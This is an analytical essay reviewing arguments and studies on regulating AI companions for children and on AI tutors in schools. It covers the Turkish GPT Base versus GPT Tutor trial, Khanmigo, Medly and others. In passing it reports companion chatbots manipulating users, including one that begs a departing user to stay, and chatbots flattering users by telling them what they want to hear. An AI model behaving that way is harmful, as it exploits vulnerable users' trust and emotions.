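Several short studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. Haidt and Rausch discount these studies partly because the researchers compared chatbots with watching YouTube or being alone, never with human company. That objection is fair for a child who could be with friends. But for a child who has none, being alone is the right comparison, and chatbots did better than that in the studies, at least for a while.

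Bernstein answers that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek out the company they need to improve. If so, a companion would comfort such a child while making the underlying problem worse. This is plausible, and it would be a good reason to worry most about the loneliest children. But she supports it with a newspaper article and the psychologists' advisory, which warns of lasting harm without measuring it.

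A presumption of harm guards against letting a dangerous product through, but not against keeping a useful one from a child who needs it. In her August 2025 essay for the newsletter, *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Bernstein admits that early rules may restrict benefits nobody yet knows about, though she replies that society usually errs in the other direction. Even if that is true, a teenager on a waiting list for counselling could still be denied a product that would help.

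How much such a teenager would lose depends on what the rules cover. Mock would keep therapy chatbots from all minors. Haidt thinks there could be a role for AI therapists someday, after years of testing. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC wants lawmakers to encourage companions with measurable benefits for young people. It also wants parents to set limits and explain why a chatbot is not comparable to a person. A supervised trial could compare using a chatbot with staying on the waiting list. Any law based on the presumption would have to allow such trials, because companies could not otherwise produce the proof of safety the law would require.

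### Reusing the laws tried on social media

Bernstein argued in her August essay that lawmakers could build on existing social media laws to regulate AI companions. States had spent years passing these laws and rewriting them after companies challenged them in court. She went through five kinds of law and explained how each could apply to companions.

| Approach | Use against companions, as of August 2025 |
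|---|---|
| Duty of care or loyalty | A Vermont law forbids designs that predictably cause emotional harm or compulsive use; a North Carolina bill would forbid creating emotional dependence |
| Limits on addictive features | Some states require reminders that the chatbot is not human; others could restrict human voices, excessive praise or declarations of affection |
| Assessing and reducing risk | A New York law and a California bill deal with conversations about suicide |
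| A minimum age | A Minnesota bill would stop minors from using chatbots for recreation |
| Parental controls | Parents could have to consent before a child uses a companion |

Bernstein distrusts parental controls most when they are the only protection. Social media involves other people, who may notice that something is wrong, but a child can talk to a chatbot in complete privacy. She wants the rules to cover any chatbot with human-like features, including ChatGPT, so that companies can't avoid them by calling a companion an assistant.

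She argues for acting quickly because companions are not yet a mainstay of youth culture and the companies' business models are still changing, so she expects weaker resistance than there was over social media. But in the Common Sense survey she cites, most teenagers had already tried a companion. That survey could also count personal chats with general assistants, so companion use may be less common than it suggests. In that case there may still be time to act early, but the danger is also less widespread. She also does not address the two main grounds on which technology companies fight such laws: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

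None of this settles how much proof a legislature needs. *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World* (Mock, 2025) recommends a "rational basis review" of the available evidence. In American constitutional law, where the phrase comes from, it means that a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. That standard is low, but lawmakers still need evidence to meet it. The presumption in the November post goes further because it lets them act without evidence of harm and puts the burden of proof on the company.

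By May 2026 Bernstein had moved to the stronger position that companies should obtain approval before selling a companion, as drug makers do, and that regulators should be able to recall those already on the market. She regards the proposed "bans" for minors as recalls, since a company could bring its product back once it had made it safe. Most recalls are voluntary, and the power to order one matters mainly because companies know it exists. She adds that no company can afford to make its companion less addictive while competitors do not, which is a good reason for a common rule even if the harm is moderate. But drug regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for particular patients. Her proposal would need a similar test for companions, specifying how long a trial should run and what would count as success.

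### Techno-skepticism

In April 2026 Haidt gave a TED talk that extended the argument from companions to all technology for children. In *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, he asks parents and legislators to make companies prove that their products are safe before children get them. He offers three principles: protect brain development through puberty, prioritize people and books over screens in education, and beware of artificial relationships for minors. Under the third, he would not give children anything that conveys that it understands or cares about them.

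The talk rests on the biologist E. O. Wilson's idea that humans are "ultrasocial" like bees and ants, with an elaborate division of labour and a love of acting as one. Haidt adds that people bond physically, by eating together, laughing, touching and moving in step. This is a good reason to protect the time children spend with others, but it applies to anything children do alone, not only to using AI. That includes reading novels, and Haidt wants children to read more books.

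He makes a better argument by granting the companies their best case, that machines could be excellent friends and partners. People would then no longer have to depend on each other, so nobody would be important to anybody else. A study showing that companions relieve loneliness would not refute this argument, which already assumes that they work. But it describes a world in which machines have replaced nearly all relationships, and a boy who talks to a chatbot at night may still have a little sister who relies on him. Some companions even imitate needing their users. Bernstein quotes one that begs a departing user to stay because it exists only for that user.

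Haidt says he would treat technology companies like any other maker of potentially dangerous products. Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) recall in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* that carmakers sold cars without seat belts for years, until researchers collected crash data and a 1968 law required the belts. Haidt and Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher who thinks social media is only one of many causes of teenage distress, now plan a regular survey of the harms teenagers encounter on each platform. The survey should give both men better evidence than they have now. A similar survey of chatbots would be useful well before anyone settles the argument about approval.

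Odgers gave her own TED talk that April, arguing that bans on social media are the wrong remedy. Platformer reports that she expects bans to push children into less regulated parts of the internet and relieve the platforms of responsibility. She would tax the platforms and spend the money on school counsellors, drop-in centres and digital mental health services. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, agrees with her and expects bans to damage young people's mental health. Platformer was disappointed that Odgers said little about the direct harms on social networks. Her warning about substitutes also applies to AI companions, because a teenager who loses one app can open a general chatbot or a worse app, though her talk did not concern AI toys.

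A four-year-old has fewer ways to get around a parent's decision about a talking bear. Haidt warns in his talk that companies are putting chatbots into dolls and teddy bears, which can comfort a child whenever parents are too busy. He fears that a child's attachment system, which is geared to whoever responds, "may well imprint or focus on the chatbot" and weaken the bond with the parents. He cites no study of such toys. Small children commonly form attachments to several people, such as a grandmother or a nanny, without losing their attachment to their parents. Haidt also says earlier in the talk that people bond by eating, laughing and touching. A child can hug a soft toy, but if he is right about bonding, the toy should still be a poor rival to a parent.

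The claim about attachment is therefore a guess, but children lose little if their parents follow the advice about toys. A child with an ordinary bear can still hug it and talk to it, and misses only the replies an AI toy would give. A lonely 16-year-old could lose much more under the same presumption, which is a reason to ask for better evidence before applying it to teenagers as strictly as to toddlers.

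## AI and tutoring in schools

Haidt would put the same burden of proof on classroom software as on companions and toys. In the TED talk, he says laptops and tablets should never have spread through schools without extensive testing, and that schools are about to repeat the mistake with AI. After Babel published a longer version of this argument in July 2026. In *Why Did We Let Big Tech Take Over Education?*, Winkleman (2026) told a London conference that schools should go back to textbooks, handwriting and human teachers.

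In an introduction to the speech, Haidt predicted that the tipping point for EdTech, the devices and software that schools use for teaching, would come in 2027. He expects the turn to be mainly against "1:1" policies, which give every pupil a laptop or tablet. He cites two early signs, Sweden's return to books and a unanimous vote by the Los Angeles school board to remove computers from pre-kindergarten through first grade. The prediction is about what governments will do, so it could come true whether or not the devices harm learning.

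### Winkleman's argument about AI

Most of the speech is about screens, and AI comes up only near the end. Winkleman accepts that AI is an excellent tool for a busy adult who has already learned to read, analyse information and organise an argument. She worries about cognitive offloading by children, who would skip the practice that gave the adult those abilities. She compares this to telling parents not to let a baby crawl because crawling is useless.

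Schools often hope to teach pupils to treat AI as a sparring partner. Winkleman thinks such lessons will fail because people tend to choose whatever takes least effort, so most teenagers will take the shortest route to a finished essay. She also says chatbots make things up and tell users what they want to hear, and that no update will fix this because both are core properties of the technology. She expects AI to divide pupils by wealth. She says Winchester College, an expensive English private school, is adopting a "paper-first" policy while Britain's poorest children get chatbot tutors.

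She cites research on screens but no study of pupils using AI. She uses much of the screen research to continue an argument the newsletter had been making since 2024.

### Horvath's case against classroom devices

The neuroscientist and former teacher Jared Cooney Horvath made that case in November 2024 in *The EdTech Revolution Has Failed*. The article collected reviews that together cover more than 2,000 studies of digital technology in teaching. The average effect sizes were 0.33 for maths, 0.25 for literacy and 0.18 for science. An effect size is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

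Horvath argues that comparing these figures with zero makes them look better than they should, because nearly everything teachers do helps a little. The average effect of 357 influences on learning was 0.4, so he regards anything below that as slower than the alternatives. The figures he quotes show a smaller effect on learning from giving every student a laptop (0.16) than from air conditioning (0.21).

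Horvath's standard of 0.4 is severe. To put its own results in context, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a review of 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, in which the median effect was 0.10. A school that insisted on 0.4 would reject most of what researchers have tested rigorously. Horn (2026), in *Hot Takes Blaming EdTech Lack Nuance*, also objects that Horvath averages studies of very different programs. Horvath's own numbers illustrate the problem, since the effect for pupils with specific learning needs was 0.61. Winkleman doubts that technology helps children with milder needs of this kind.

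Horvath's main explanation for the weak results is distraction. He estimates that young Americans spend 198 hours a year using devices for schoolwork and 2,028 hours on other things, mostly entertainment. They bring those habits to class, where students with laptops are typically off task for 38 minutes of every hour. This is a reason to lock down devices or put them away. It has little bearing on AI, because a pupil whose laptop opens only a chatbot has no games to play and can still use the chatbot to avoid thinking.

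Lobbyists fighting state bills to regulate EdTech said there was no evidence of harm from new products. In *EdTech is Borrowing Zuckerberg's Playbook* (After Babel, February 2026), Horvath compares this with Mark Zuckerberg's defence of Instagram's beauty filters in court, which relied on the lack of causal proof that the filters hurt children. Horvath admits that the lobbyists' statement is often true, but notes that companies change their products before anyone can finish studying them, and that no ethics board would let researchers expose children to a suspected danger just to prove it. He would make the companies demonstrate a lasting benefit instead.

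He supports the charge of harm with test scores from Utah, where maths results rose by 0.76 points a year until 2013 and fell by 0.39 points a year after 2014, when the state introduced a computerised test. He acknowledges that this is a correlation. One reader replied that smartphones, curricula and reading habits changed in the same years, and that "EdTech" covers everything from calculators to adaptive tutors. Haidt similarly concedes in the TED talk that he cannot prove that screens caused the fall in national scores, and that his own children have learned a lot from Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises.

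Horvath is right that products change quickly, but the ethical obstacle is smaller than he suggests, since researchers have randomly assigned thousands of pupils to use AI tutors or do without them.

### What the paper test measured

Winkleman cites one large experiment, by the education researcher John Jerrim. As she describes it, 3,000 students took tests in maths, science and reading, half doing all their work on paper and half on a computer. The paper group scored 20 points higher, which she equates to six months of extra schooling.

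The experiment was a field trial for PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. According to Tes' *Policymakers should not draw conclusions from Pisa results*, the organisers randomly assigned pupils in Germany, Ireland and Sweden to answer the same questions on paper or on a computer. Nobody had taught the two groups differently, so the result shows that pupils do worse when they take a test on a computer but does not measure how much they learn from one. Save Our Schools' *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results* puts the average gap at 22 points in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden, and applies the comparison with six months of schooling only to Germany.

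The experiment also complicates the newsletter's argument from falling scores. PISA moved to computers in 2015, so some of the decline since then could be due to the new format, although the organisers adjusted the results for this.

### Better in practice, worse in the exam

A trial in Turkey supports Winkleman much better than the PISA experiment does. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports on the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in the autumn of 2023. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

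The groups differed only in what they could use during the practice period. One had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same AI model, GPT-4, but with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
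|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Each AI group's figure is the textbook group's average plus the tool's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half, but its users then scored 17% lower than the textbook group on the exam.

One of the practice problems shows how this can happen. It asked for the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil working alone has to:

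1. find the slope of the given line, which is 2/3;
2. remember that parallel lines have the same slope;
3. write the new line as y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2);
4. simplify this to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

A pupil with GPT Base could ask for the answer, as most did, and copy the last line. Both pupils would get full marks for practice. The exam might then ask for a line through a different point, parallel to a different line. The copied equation would not help, and the pupil who copied it would not have practised any of the four steps.

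GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, which was still better than pupils did with their textbooks. Bastani and colleagues checked whether its bad explanations had misled pupils, but found no sign that pupils did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem it reasoned about badly. Arithmetic slips, which pupils might have caught by reading the working, also lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did. Both results suggest that pupils copied answers without reading the explanations.

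Winkleman is right that pupils can use AI to skip learning, and that many will. She also blames the chatbot's made-up answers, but they were not the main problem here. AI models have become much more accurate since 2023, and a more accurate GPT Base would have given pupils more correct answers to copy.

GPT Tutor's users did as well in the exam as the textbook group, which counts against a general rule that chatbots harm learning. The harm depended on what the chatbot gave students. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 under a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

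However, the safeguards did not produce extra learning. GPT Tutor's users scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but did no better in the exam, although they believed they had. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have believed it too. Winkleman also warns of a long-term decline in ability, but this trial cannot show one because each exam came straight after the practice.

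### The case for AI tutors

Other researchers have found large gains. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested an AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. One week, half the students studied a topic at home with the tutor while the others learned it in class, and the next week the groups swapped. The classes were good ones, where students worked on problems together and the instructor gave feedback. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same problems and feedback notes he planned to use in class, and told it to make students try before it revealed an answer.

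Students started with a median score of 2.75 and reached 3.5 after a class or 4.5 after a session with the tutor. The tutor session typically took 49 minutes, compared with 60 for the class. After adjusting for earlier physics results and other differences, the researchers estimated the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations or more. But they had 142 test results from the AI sessions and 174 from the classes. If less motivated students were more likely to skip the session at home, the comparison would overstate the tutor's benefit. The students were also Harvard undergraduates, who have already done most of the learning that Winkleman fears children will miss.

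Kestin and colleagues attribute their result to the limits of teaching a whole class. A teacher has to choose one pace, which is too fast for some students and too slow for others, and cannot answer every question when it comes up. A private tutor can adapt to one student's pace and answer questions as they arise, but there will never be enough private tutors for everyone. An AI tutor can let each student stop, ask questions and go back. The researchers don't want AI tutors to replace teachers. They would have students first learn new material with the AI tutor at home, leaving class time for group work and harder problems. They would test those skills in person, where students can't use a chatbot.

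This arrangement partly resembles what Winkleman wants. It also deals with a problem that the turn against classroom devices Haidt predicts would not solve, since students could still have chatbots write their essays at home.

### Trials in schools

The longest school trial so far tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy added to its exercises. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years, ending in 2026. Some used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions, and the researchers had set the tutor to coach them without giving answers. Being assigned to the program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For pupils who took part actively all year, the estimated gain was 0.14.

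Khan Academy points out that the comparison group also used educational software, so the 0.14 may be a gain over other software rather than over paper. But Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy's exercises produce similar gains without AI. This fits Haidt's concession about the website and gives little reason to credit the chatbot.

According to LA School Report, pupils consulted Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised and after only 17% of their mistakes. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called its release a "non-event" for students. Winkleman's point about effort may explain this low use as well as it explains the copying in Turkey. Chatbots that give answers attract pupils who want to avoid work, but few pupils may want to use one that withholds them. The Turkish pupils did use GPT Tutor heavily, but they had a teacher in the room and nothing else to open on their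 laptops.

A shorter trial in British schools had a more encouraging result. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared pupils who used an AI tutor called Medly to revise for GCSE science, exams usually taken at 16, with pupils who revised as usual. The Medly group scored 13.95 marks on average and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. The true effect could be larger or smaller, depending on who left.

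Not every student with an ordinary chatbot uses it as a shortcut. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, college students gained about a quarter more from a study session if they could use AI, and some of the advantage remained a week later. Access to AI also made them more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the immediate result. In a university course on mathematical proof, by contrast, students who used a chatbot more did worse in a later exam, even after the researchers accounted for earlier results and confidence. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) suggests the likely reason is that students let the chatbot do their reasoning, but students struggling with the course may also have asked for more help.

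### Chatbots for the poor

Winkleman's prediction about rich and poor is harder to test because she offers only one school as evidence of what the elite are doing and does not name the tutoring schemes she has in mind. Companies are trying their tutors on poorer pupils. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of Google's Gemini with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in one district of Sierra Leone. Whether such pupils lose out depends on what teaching they would otherwise have had, and for most of them the alternative is not an elite school like Winchester.

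The Turkish trial gives some reason to doubt that chatbots will close the gap between strong and weak pupils. Both versions of the chatbot narrowed the gap during practice, but the narrowing did not last into the exam.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a study by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, compared a chatbot with human tutors among 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils whose tutor used AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. But a human tutor checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it, so the pupils in the AI group also had a person looking after them.

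*StudentBench* (2026) removed that person and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The researchers had decided in advance to count gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. People preparing for graduate school have chosen to study, unlike some 12-year-olds in remedial maths classes.
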